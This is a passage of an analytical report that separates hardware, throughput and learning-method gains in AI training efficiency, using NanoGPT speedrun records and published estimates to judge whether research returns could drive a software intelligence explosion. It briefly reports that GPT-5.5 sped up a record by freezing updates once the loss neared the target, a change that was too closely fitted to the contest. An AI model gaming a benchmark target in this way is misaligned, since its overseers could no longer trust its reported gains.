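The hardware part of this split is probably too large. It assumes the H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second, but for 16-bit numbers Nvidia gives that figure only for matrices in which half the entries are zero. The maximum for ordinary matrices is half that. Correcting for this cuts the hardware factor to about 5 and raises the remainder to about 4.5. The remainder is very uncertain in any case. Gundlach says the prices and the number of passes could easily be off by a factor of four, and that with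 20 passes instead of his 10, the throughput gain would be below 1, which he calls nonsensical.

With a similar correction, Karpathy's figure can serve as a check on Whitfill's. If chips improved by a factor of 5.5 to 11 per dollar, software of every kind accounts for a factor of 55 to 110 in the 600-fold fall in cost, far less than Whitfill's 707. The two estimates use different tests, and probably different sizes of GPT-2, so they needn't agree. But a 32-bit baseline would also produce a gap in this direction, because a comparison in dollars starts from what the 2019 chips could do in bf16.

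### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented recent series comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that METR analysed in April. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text in the least time. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, over which training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Every record comes with its code, so readers can see what changed.

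The NanoGPT speedrun measures wall-clock time on fixed hardware, and its records include every kind of software change. Record 3 introduced Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models later adopted. Record 7 upgraded PyTorch, the programming library. Record 12 used a newly released tool for writing attention kernels and made training 30% faster. Record 60 merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a change to the training text that gave each chip the openings of at least 16 documents per step, so that one long document could not dominate what the model learned from that step.

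Many records combine several changes, so sorting them by type doesn't cleanly separate throughput from learning methods. Gundlach instead had AI tools estimate the number of training operations for each record, then compared the fall in operations with the fall in time. Over the whole contest, reducing operations made training about 28 times faster, while all other changes made it only about 1.1 times faster. Throughput therefore contributed about 3% of the growth in this series, compared with nearly half in the 700-fold figure, although both measure time on fixed hardware.

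This is largely because the contest began with a program that already used bf16, FlashAttention and other fast kernels. Its utilisation was about 35%, so even perfect use of the chips would have made it less than three times faster. Gundlach suggests that throughput gains may have been very important before 2024 and that little room was left for them by then. His estimate of the operations is approximate, and the gap between operations and time was wider in a second contest with a larger model.

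The opposite is true for learning methods. The starting program used an old model design, and the contestants could improve it with ideas that researchers had published over several years. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and only 1.6 to new inventions. The 31-fold improvement in under two years therefore came mostly from catching up with existing research. Gundlach spreads the fall in operations over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives his rate of 1.6× a year.

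That rate leaves out better data, because all contestants must use the same text. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would add another factor of around 10 since 2019. He considers this estimate hard to interpret because it rests mostly on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

METR's July note gives examples of both kinds of gain from single changes. METR gave several AI models up to $10,000 each in computing and usage costs to improve record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. GPT-5.5 found a faster way to load training text onto the chips, for a 0.4% gain. This is a throughput gain, because the training run does the same calculations with less idle time. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and rebalanced its stages, which reduced the number of operations and saved 0.6 to 0.8% of the time. In METR's repeat measurements, the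 complete solutions were about 1% and 1.5% faster than the record.

Some reductions in operations may be of little use outside the contest. GPT-5.5 also saved about 0.5% by stopping updates to large parts of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected that change as too closely fitted to the target, but a FLOP series would have counted it in full.

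Small throughput gains are also hard to measure because supposedly identical machines run at slightly different speeds. Contestants therefore rerun the previous record on their own machine and subtract their improvement from its official time. In METR's example, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's machine took 86.74 to reproduce it. The new code took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, an improvement of 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 85.58. The log thus accumulates small differences measured on different machines. As runs get shorter, fixed overhead such as loading data also takes up a larger share of the time. Gundlach recommends measuring operations and training samples instead if the results are to apply elsewhere.

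### How large throughput gains can be

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, which limits the gains from better kernels and scheduling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a kernel at 50% efficiency, where efficiency can at most double. Learning methods have no such obvious limit, and the paper notes that some algorithms have become orders of magnitude more efficient.

Published figures for large training runs suggest that utilisation roughly doubled and then stopped rising. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports 21% for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, and 46% for Google's own model. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on much faster chips. Averaged over these four years, the doubling is about 0.17 a year in natural logarithms, but all of it came in the first two years. From 40%, utilisation can rise by at most a further factor of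 2.5.

Lower precision raises that ceiling by increasing the chip's maximum speed. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles that speed, and going from 8-bit to 4-bit can roughly double it again. But this requires chips with circuits for the new format, so part of the gain comes from hardware. These gains also can't continue for long, since there are only a few bits left to remove.

Even a large speedup to one kernel may shorten a whole training run only slightly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best ones. The system made a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, in which case no speedup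 to that kernel could shorten training by more than about 5%.

Anthropic's results on a training-code task look much larger. The company gives its models the code for training a small language model and measures how much faster they can make it. In June 2026 it reported that the speedup had risen from about 3× for its model of May 2025 to about 52× for its model of April 2026. These figures measure how good the AI models are at a fixed exercise. Each model starts from the same code, so the April model's gains don't build on the May model's, and the increase does not amount to 17-fold progress in a year.

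The exercise also leaves far more room for improvement than a company's own training software does. Code must start out very slow to be sped up 52×, whereas a training run at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better use of its chips. Converting the result into a growth rate for efficiency would require knowing how much the same AI models sped up Anthropic's real training runs.

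### Changes that affect both operations and speed

On fixed hardware, training time equals the number of operations divided by the number the chips do per second. One can therefore define the throughput gain as the speedup divided by the factor by which operations fell. This always gives an answer, but the answer can be odd for techniques that change both the number of operations and the throughput.

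Quantisation, the use of fewer bits per number, usually raises throughput. But rounding can make a model slightly worse, so it needs more training to reach the same result. Suppose a new format makes each step 30% faster but the model needs 5% more steps. Training is then 1.30/1.05, or 1.24, times as fast, while the number of operations rises by 5%. Efficiency therefore improves in a series measured in training time but falls slightly in one measured in FLOP. Speedrun contestants make this trade when they run some steps in bf16 and accept a minimal increase in loss.

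Speculative decoding speeds up a large model that has already been trained. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once instead of producing them one at a time. The chips do more operations in total, because the small model also has to run and the large one rejects some of the drafts. But they spend less time waiting for data from memory, so the text appears sooner. Although the method is an algorithmic improvement, it counts here as a throughput gain because it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed.

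Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the others. This reduces operations, so it counts as a learning-method gain even if the model learns no better than before. The time saved depends on the kernel. If attention makes up 20% of the operations and a sparse version halves that amount, the total falls by 10%, but training takes just as long unless the kernel can skip the unneeded work. In such cases a FLOP series overstates the practical gain. The attention tool behind record 12 in the speedrun was useful because it let contestants run new attention patterns quickly without writing a kernel for each one.

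A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues take the saving in operations to be a factor of 2, based on other published work. But the chips have to hold all the experts in memory and pass tokens between them, which usually lowers utilisation. If utilisation fell by a fifth, the learning-method gain of 2 would be multiplied by a throughput gain of 0.8, making training 1.6 times as fast. If engineers later restored the lost utilisation by writing better communication code, they would produce a throughput gain of 1.25, but this would only complete the saving that a FLOP series had already counted in full.

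Throughput work can also make possible training runs that no efficiency series would include. Gundlach argues that much of the effort on faster attention and on dividing work between chips serves this purpose, because the largest models would be impractical to train without it. An efficiency series compares the resources needed to reach the same result at different times, so there is no earlier figure to compare if nobody could have trained a model of that size before.

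## How pooling the two kinds of gain moves the estimate

Including throughput gains in an efficiency series raises the estimate of r. We can use the Jones law alone to work out by how much, and when the higher value is the right one to compare with the threshold of 1. The derivations below are this report's own, except for those with a cited source.

### Why the returns add

Write efficiency as the product of a throughput part and a learning-method part, A = S · H. The growth rates of the two parts then add:

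g_A = g_S + g_H

Suppose each part follows its own Jones law, so that S has a return r_S = λ_S/β_S and H has a return r_H = λ_H/β_H. Systems engineers work on S, researchers work on H, and both groups grow at the same rate, g_I. Under balanced growth, g_S equals r_S · g_I and g_H equals r_H · g_I. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research input gives

g_A / g_I = r_S + r_H

The pooled estimate is the sum of the two returns rather than their average, because the same yearly growth in research input produces both gains, and the gains multiply. If S and H each have a return of 0.6, a series that includes both gives an r of 1.2, even though neither reaches the threshold alone.

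The total return is the same however finely efficiency is divided. Splitting H into better optimisers and better architectures would give two smaller returns that still sum to r_H. Leaving out a part lowers the estimate by that part's full return.

Suppose learning methods improve by a factor of 2.5 a year and throughput by a factor of 1.3, while research input triples.

| What the series includes | Improvement per year | Growth rate | Growth rate divided by 1.10 |
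|---|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | 2.5× | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Throughput | 1.3× | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Both | 3.25× | 1.18 | 1.07 |

Throughput supplies less than a quarter of the combined growth, but including it raises the estimate above the threshold. Any throughput growth above 1.2× a year would be enough, because 1.2 times the 2.5× growth from learning improvements equals 3×, the growth in research input.

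An estimate already near 1 is especially sensitive to this choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which puts r at exactly 1. The efficiency figure comes from a study of the computation needed for training, so it excludes throughput. Adding throughput growth of 1.3× a year would raise r to 1.24.

### When the sum is the right number

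The sum describes how efficiency responded to research in the past. Whether it predicts acceleration depends on how much each kind of gain would add to an automated workforce. Let w_S be the percentage by which research input rises when throughput rises by 1%, and let w_H be the same for learning methods. Then

I = c · S^(w_S) · H^(w_H)

and research input grows at the rate g_I = w_S · g_S + w_H · g_H. Each part's Jones law, in logarithms and differentiated with respect to time, gives one equation:

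growth rate of g_S = λ_S · g_I − β_S · g_S

growth rate of g_H = λ_H · g_I − β_H · g_H

Multiply the first equation by w_S/β_S and the second by w_H/β_H, then add them. The last terms combine into −g_I, which leaves

(w_S/β_S) · (growth rate of g_S) + (w_H/β_H) · (growth rate of g_H) = (w_S · r_S + w_H · r_H − 1) · g_I

The left-hand side is a weighted total of how quickly the two kinds of progress are speeding up. Since g_I is positive, this total is positive exactly when

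w_S · r_S + w_H · r_H > 1

When the condition holds, both kinds of progress eventually accelerate. One kind can still slow down for a while if it started faster than research could sustain, but the other speeds up by more than enough to compensate.

If both weights are 1, the condition becomes r_S + r_H > 1, and the pooled estimate is the right one. Chan and colleagues describe two cases in which a weight of 1 makes sense. If a gain reduces the compute needed to run AI systems, the same chips can run proportionally more of them. If it reduces the compute needed for training, a company can train a more capable system with the same chips. In that second case, research input rises in proportion only if capability translates linearly into an effective number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". They also say it is unclear how to weight different kinds of efficiency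 gain in a single measure of software quality.

With unequal weights, the pooled estimate can be too high or too low. In the example, if w_H is 1, w_S has to be at least 0.7 for progress to accelerate. If w_S is 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.95, which is below the threshold, while the pooled estimate is still 1.07. But if w_H is above 1.2, learning methods can sustain acceleration without gains in throughput, and the lower estimate of 0.83 is misleading instead.

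The weighted condition is a small case of a more general result. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study networks of technologies that help to improve each other, and find that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* restates their condition in terms of a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in one technology rises when the level of another rises by 1%. For throughput and learning methods, the matrix is:

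| | S rises by 1% | H rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the yearly improvement in S | 1 − β_S + λ_S · w_S | λ_S · w_H |
| Effect on the yearly improvement in H | λ_H · w_S | 1 − β_H + λ_H · w_H |

Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. Roughly speaking, the matrix scales a certain mix of gains in S and H without changing its proportions, and this eigenvalue is the scaling factor. With two technologies, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when w_S · r_S + w_H · r_H exceeds 1. In the example, if both λs and both weights are 1, the eigenvalue is 1.10. If throughput gains add nothing to research input, so that w_S is 0, it falls to 0.80.

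Davidson and colleagues apply their condition to much larger loops, including those that run through the rest of the economy. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The same reasoning implies that several loops within software research, each too weak to sustain acceleration alone, can also sustain it together as long as each keeps working.

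### The ceiling on throughput

Throughput may not keep growing for long enough to matter. A kernel at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can only double its speed, which at 1.3× a year takes

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

After that, g_S is zero, and the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth falls from 1.07 to 0.83. Growth from speedups would probably fade sooner, because the last few percent of a chip's speed are the hardest to reach. Halving precision twice, on chips that support it, could raise the total possible speedup to a factor of eight, enough for about eight years of growth at 1.3× a year.

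Automated research would shorten these periods. If AI systems improved kernels ten times as fast as people do, they would use up the first factor of two in about three months. The ceiling would still limit the total gain from throughput, and faster research would only reach it sooner.

A final doubling of throughput would still be useful. If λ and both weights equal 1, it would permanently double research input, and learning methods would at first improve twice as fast. But with r_H at 0.83, each doubling of H takes 15% longer than the one before, so after about five more doublings of H, progress would slow to its pace before the throughput gain.

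Throughput growth also could not last long enough for a pooled r of 1.07 to produce a dramatic acceleration. If the pooled series follows a single Jones law with λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 5% less time than the last, so a tenfold increase in the pace of progress would take 49 doublings. If throughput kept supplying its present share of growth, it would have to contribute about 11 of those doublings, or a roughly 1,900-fold gain. Even the generous estimate above leaves room for only an eightfold gain.

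### Growth spurts and costs that add

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". In its model, overall efficiency depends on two sub-algorithms, and AI helps improve only one. Progress on that one feeds back into research and may accelerate for a time. It stalls once the algorithm nears a natural limit, or once the other accounts for most of the remaining cost.

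The second cause can stop a spurt even if neither algorithm has a ceiling. Suppose a training run needs both algorithms and their costs add, so that

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Each of the two algorithms starts out using 50 of the run's 100 chip-hours. AI systems then repeatedly improve the second algorithm, while the first stays the same.

| Efficiency of the second algorithm | Chip-hours for the whole run | Overall gain from the latest doubling | Second algorithm's share of the cost |
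|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | – | 50% |
| 2× | 75 | 1.33× | 33% |
| 4× | 62.5 | 1.20× | 20% |
| 8× | 56.3 | 1.11× | 11% |
| 16× | 53.1 | 1.06× | 6% |

The last column also gives the elasticity of overall efficiency, which is the percentage gain from a further 1% improvement in the second algorithm. This elasticity falls toward zero, and after the first few doublings of the second algorithm's efficiency, each further doubling roughly halves it. Improving the second algorithm alone can never make the run more than twice as efficient as it was at the start.

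Gains from throughput and learning methods multiply, so neither limits the other in this way. Making the chips 10% faster saves the same share of training time no matter how few operations remain. But within throughput, the times taken by the parts of each training step add up, so if an engineer speeds up only the attention kernel, the rest of the step soon takes most of the time.

The formula for pooled returns also changes if the two algorithms' costs add together. When both improve, the growth rate of overall efficiency is the average of their growth rates, weighted by each algorithm's share of the cost. The algorithm that improves more slowly takes up a growing share of the cost, so in the long run the combined return approaches the lower of the two returns. For example, with returns of 0.83 and 0.24 and equal starting costs, the combined return starts at 0.54 and falls toward 0.24. If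 the gains multiplied instead, the combined return would be 1.07, the sum of the two.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different argument to conclude that the lower of two returns determines how strongly progress accelerates. It divides AI progress into efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, because tasks cannot easily replace one another. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

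The paper's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency estimate matches the worked example by coincidence. Adding the two estimates would give 4.52, far above the threshold, while the model gives 1.07. The paper's simulations draw each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them, and an explosion occurs in 49%.

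Better kernels and better learning methods can both make a system cheaper to run, so both can raise efficiency in the paper's sense. In this model, their returns to efficiency still add, and the total must then be compared with the return to capability. The choice of what to include in the efficiency series therefore matters a great deal. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

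Growth spurts are a particular risk when researchers estimate r from recent data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expects AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many. For example, an automatic test can confirm that a kernel's output is correct and measure its speed in minutes. If AI systems make throughput jump first, a pooled series will rise steeply and r will look high, just as the gains with the lowest ceiling are running out. The paper adds that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. A few quick doublings could also lead sooner to AI systems that are better at improving learning methods.

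### Whether new chips reopen the room for tuning

A limit on how fast one kernel can run on one chip need not limit throughput work as a whole, because room for gains keeps reappearing. New chips are harder to use fully, new number formats raise the maximum speed, and new architectures need new kernels. Engineers have been tuning software for each generation of hardware for decades.

Much of this work, however, recovers efficiency that the new chip or architecture had lost. Suppose every new generation of chips lowers utilisation from 55% to 35%, as the move from the A100 to the H100 did for Karpathy's GPT-2 recipe, and engineers take two years to bring it back to 55%. They would raise throughput 1.57× in each generation, or about 1.25× a year. A series that links these improvements without counting the drops would add 0.21 to r. In the earlier example, r would then stay at 1.04 indefinitely,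 even though utilisation would be 55% at the end of every cycle.

The same can happen with architectures, as when engineers restore the utilisation lost with a mixture-of-experts model. Testing whether throughput has a lasting return would require measuring utilisation at the same point in each cycle, for example two years after each chip's release. If utilisation at that point keeps rising from one generation to the next, the growth is lasting, though utilisation cannot exceed 100%. If it stays level, the long-run return to throughput is zero.

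The case for recurring gains is also weakest in the scenario where the threshold for r is 1, because no new chips arrive to reopen the gap. New architectures could still reopen it, but new number formats would help little without new chips. If new chips keep arriving, throughput work remains valuable, but the threshold for r is below 1.

With a fixed stock of chips, however, learning methods could improve somewhat faster than past growth rates suggest. Many engineers now work to keep utilisation from falling as the hardware changes. They count as research input, although their work adds nothing to long-run efficiency. If the chips stopped changing, these engineers, or the AI systems that replaced them, could switch to work that improves long-run efficiency.

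### When output and input cover different work

A pooled efficiency series includes the work of systems engineers, but leaving them out of the measure of research input changes the estimate of r only if their numbers grow at a different rate from everyone else's. This is because r is a ratio of growth rates, with the growth of research input as the denominator. Chan and colleagues make the same point about neighbouring fields, which can be left out of a measure of research labour without error only if labour in those fields grew at the same rate.

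The series can include throughput or not, and the input can include systems engineers or not, which gives four combinations. The table shows all four for the earlier example, with researchers tripling each year and three possible growth rates for engineers. Each group accounts for half of research spending, and the combined input grows at the average of their growth rates, weighted by spending.

| Efficiency series | Research input | Engineers 3× a year | Engineers 2× a year | Engineers 4× a year |
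|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of gain | Both groups | 1.07 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Both kinds of gain | Researchers only | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Learning methods only | Both groups | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| Learning methods only | Researchers only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| *r_S + r_H, each from its own input* | | *1.07* | *1.21* | *1.02* |

When the two groups grow equally fast, only the choice of efficiency series affects the estimate. Adding the engineers to the input does not offset the effect of counting their output.

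When the groups grow at different rates, a mismatch between the output and input being compared can put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the number of engineers only doubles each year, comparing gains in learning methods with the combined input gives 1.02, although the true return to learning methods is 0.83. The engineers' slow growth lowers the denominator, and the numerator doesn't include their output.

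The estimate is still wrong when it includes both groups and both kinds of gain. If the number of engineers quadruples each year, the pooled estimate is 0.95, while the two returns sum to 1.02. Learning methods produce most of the growth in efficiency, but the estimate divides that growth by the average growth in inputs, which the rapid increase in engineers raises. The pooled estimate equals the sum of the returns only when both inputs grow at the same rate. Estimating each return from its own input avoids the error.

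Existing estimates fall into different rows. The Stockfish estimate includes both kinds of gain and both kinds of work. The SAT solver estimate includes faster code but leaves out programmers who improve the code without publishing. The computer vision estimate leaves out throughput and counts only authors, so it is closest to the fourth row. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares a fall in training computation with an input that includes total staff at leading companies. That is closest to the third row, where unequal growth can be most misleading.

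The estimate of 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* falls between an estimate that leaves throughput out and one that counts it in full. It uses an efficiency growth rate of 0.92, which is a weighted average of four published rates. Half the weight goes to a rate inferred from the prices of open models, which includes throughput gains to the extent that sellers pass them on. The other half goes to three rates based on counts of operations, which leave throughput out. The average therefore includes about half of throughput growth. If throughput grew by 1.3× a year, leaving it out entirely would lower the estimate from 1.07 to about 0.92, and counting it in full would raise it to about 1.22.

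The paper also acknowledges that its growth rates come from different periods. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff growth rate of 0.86 a year comes largely from the period since late 2022. A short burst of tuning during the 19 months of price data would raise the numerator without a matching change in the denominator.

Separate figures for researchers and engineers at the leading companies would resolve much of this. They would allow separate estimates of r_S and r_H, provided that the efficiency data also separated the two kinds of gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists these figures among the data that companies could publish.

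## How fast learning methods have improved, and at what scale

The return to learning methods, r_H, depends on how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. Researchers rarely measure that fall directly for leading language models, because retraining a large model with old methods would cost too much. They estimate how much the growth in training computation should have improved the models, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. Economists measure total factor productivity the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

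### Progress as a residual

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the calculation with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year.

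To convert this into computation, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share almost the same training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect computation. The time horizon rose with roughly the 0.454 power of training computation, which means that doubling the computation lengthened the horizon by 37%. The growth rate of efficiency is then

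g_A = (growth of time horizon) / 0.454 − (growth of training computation)

The first term is about 2.6 a year in natural-log units. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that learning methods improved by 1.265 a year, or roughly 3.5×, which implies that training computation grew by about 1.35 a year, or 3.9×.

A small error in the exponent has a large effect, because the calculation subtracts one large number from another. If the exponent were 10% lower, the estimate would rise to 4.7× a year, and if it were 10% higher, the estimate would fall to 2.8×. With research input tripling every year, r would be 1.42 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Whitfill and colleagues report a much wider 95% interval, from 1.9× to 37× a year. They also warn that two families of models may not represent the rest.

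Because the gain from better methods is calculated by subtraction, it absorbs every error in the other terms. These errors include wrong guesses at utilisation and computation that analysts don't count as training. For example, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total omits the computation that went into the large model.

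Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, raise a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the computation for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But reasoning models need much more computation to run, and a residual based on training computation doesn't include it. Spread over three years, a tenfold gain adds 0.77 to the yearly growth rate of efficiency and 0.70 to r.

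### The published rates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the residual method to a broader measure of capability. They fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests to a single scale, on which each model has a capability and each test a difficulty. They then modelled capability as

capability = k · log(training computation) + b

Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the training methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, reaching the same performance took about 6× less computation each year than the year before (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

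The value of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first generation implies efficiency growth of 5× a year, the second 4×, and Llama 3.1 20×. These correspond to an r of 1.46, 1.26 and 2.73. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. After also allowing for statistical uncertainty within each family, they give a range from 1× a year, which means no improvement in learning methods, to 50×.

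An earlier study with the same lead author, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), covered only pre-training and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is an improvement of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The rounding raises r from 0.95 to exactly 1.00. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later argument by Whitfill that the study's estimate of the total gain may be about ten times too high, because the models with better methods also tended to use more computation. That correction would lower the yearly rate to about 2.2× and r to 0.73.

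*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also attributes rates of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier to Gundlach and colleagues. It attributes a rate of 10× a year for the whole process of building a model to Anson Ho's 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table converts all these rates to r by dividing each rate's logarithm by the logarithm of 3, assuming that research input triples each year.

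| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pre-training | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Pre-training | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3× | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| Ho and colleagues | Whole process | 6× | 1.63 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10× | 2.10 |

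The current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives lower figures than those in the table. Its frontier rate is 2.1× a year, which gives an r of 0.68. For training runs of 10^16 operations, which are tiny by today's standards, it estimates a total gain of about 20× in ten years, or 1.35× a year, which gives an r of 0.27.

The rates differ partly because the three lowest exclude post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The three highest include it because they compare finished models. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of r leave out post-training improvements, which could make those estimates too low.

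The 3.5× and 6× estimates both cover the whole process, so they differ because of their methods. One measures capability by the length of software tasks, and the other uses scores on many kinds of tests. They also estimate the effect of computation from different sets of models. Their ranges overlap almost completely, so the data don't show that one rate is higher than the other.

The estimated rate also depends on which models are compared. The 6× figure is based on the most capable models at each date. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the best methods for their computation, whatever their capability, their estimate rose to 9× a year.

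The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation focused on risks from advanced AI, has published a still higher range of 16× to 60× a year. This range is for catch-up progress, the fall in the computation that later developers need to match a capability someone else has already reached. These developers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, so their savings come partly from work and computation the leaders have already put in. A rate for catch-up progress is therefore weak evidence of how fast the leaders can advance.

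### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments that avoid most of the problems with residuals. They started from a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time. The table shows how much computation each modern choice saved compared with an older or simpler alternative.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain in efficiency |
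|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer's calculation | Rescaling it after | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Two other schedules | Less than 1.05× |

The gains were smaller in combination. Reversing four changes made since 2017 should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55 if the separate gains multiplied, but it reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, they measured a gain of 7.9×, not the predicted 21.7×. An old component may work worse in a modern design than in the one it was built for, which would exaggerate how much its replacement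 contributed. Multiplying gains from separate papers would exaggerate efficiency growth, and r, for the same reason.

The total gain at small scale is about 76×, even when it includes other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Because of this gap, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some methods help more as training runs get larger.

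The experiments compared Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, with the learning rate tuned for each type. The Transformers improved faster as computation increased. After subtracting 1.9, the part of the loss that no model can remove, the loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformers and −0.067 for the LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage can be measured by how many times as much computation an LSTM needs to reach the same loss. With these exponents, that multiple grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation.

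The advantage was 7.9× at one level of loss within the experiments and 29× at a lower one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017 training runs, it is about 77×. By contrast, a Transformer with four older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so the smaller changes since 2017 helped about equally at every scale tested.

A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing computation better between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in computation into larger models. Two years later, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the newer rule's efficiency advantage was small for training runs around 2020 but had reached a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Above about 10^23 operations, this advantage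 grows roughly with the square root of computation. The calculation assumes that developers followed each recommendation while it was current, but whether they did is unknown for many models.

For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the estimated gains since 2012 are as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352× | Yes |
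| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | Yes |
| Smaller changes and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | No |
| All together | about 3,360× | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to the 22,000× estimate is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, methods nobody tested or errors in the extrapolation.

The extrapolation is long, since the target run uses about 65,000 times as much computation as the largest Transformer in the experiments should have needed. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, while the results at 10^16 operations stayed the same, the total would be 485× or about 35,900×. Over 11 years, r would then be 0.51 or 0.87, below 1 in both cases. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

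### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

A software intelligence explosion happens on a fixed stock of chips, but the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. When a method's advantage increases with scale, part of that growth looks like algorithmic progress. If researchers had stopped inventing after they combined the Transformer with the Chinchilla rule and mixture-of-experts, the advantage over LSTMs would still have grown by about 63% a year as companies trained larger models. That growth adds 0.44 to r, whereas the advantage over ordinary Transformers would have stayed at twofold and added nothing. The growth rate of an efficiency series that includes scale-dependent methods therefore depends on which old model is the baseline.

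*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two simple models to show what this means for an explosion. Let C be capability, T training computation and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual model is

C = A · T

Here better algorithms always help. The alternative is an extreme case of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) · T

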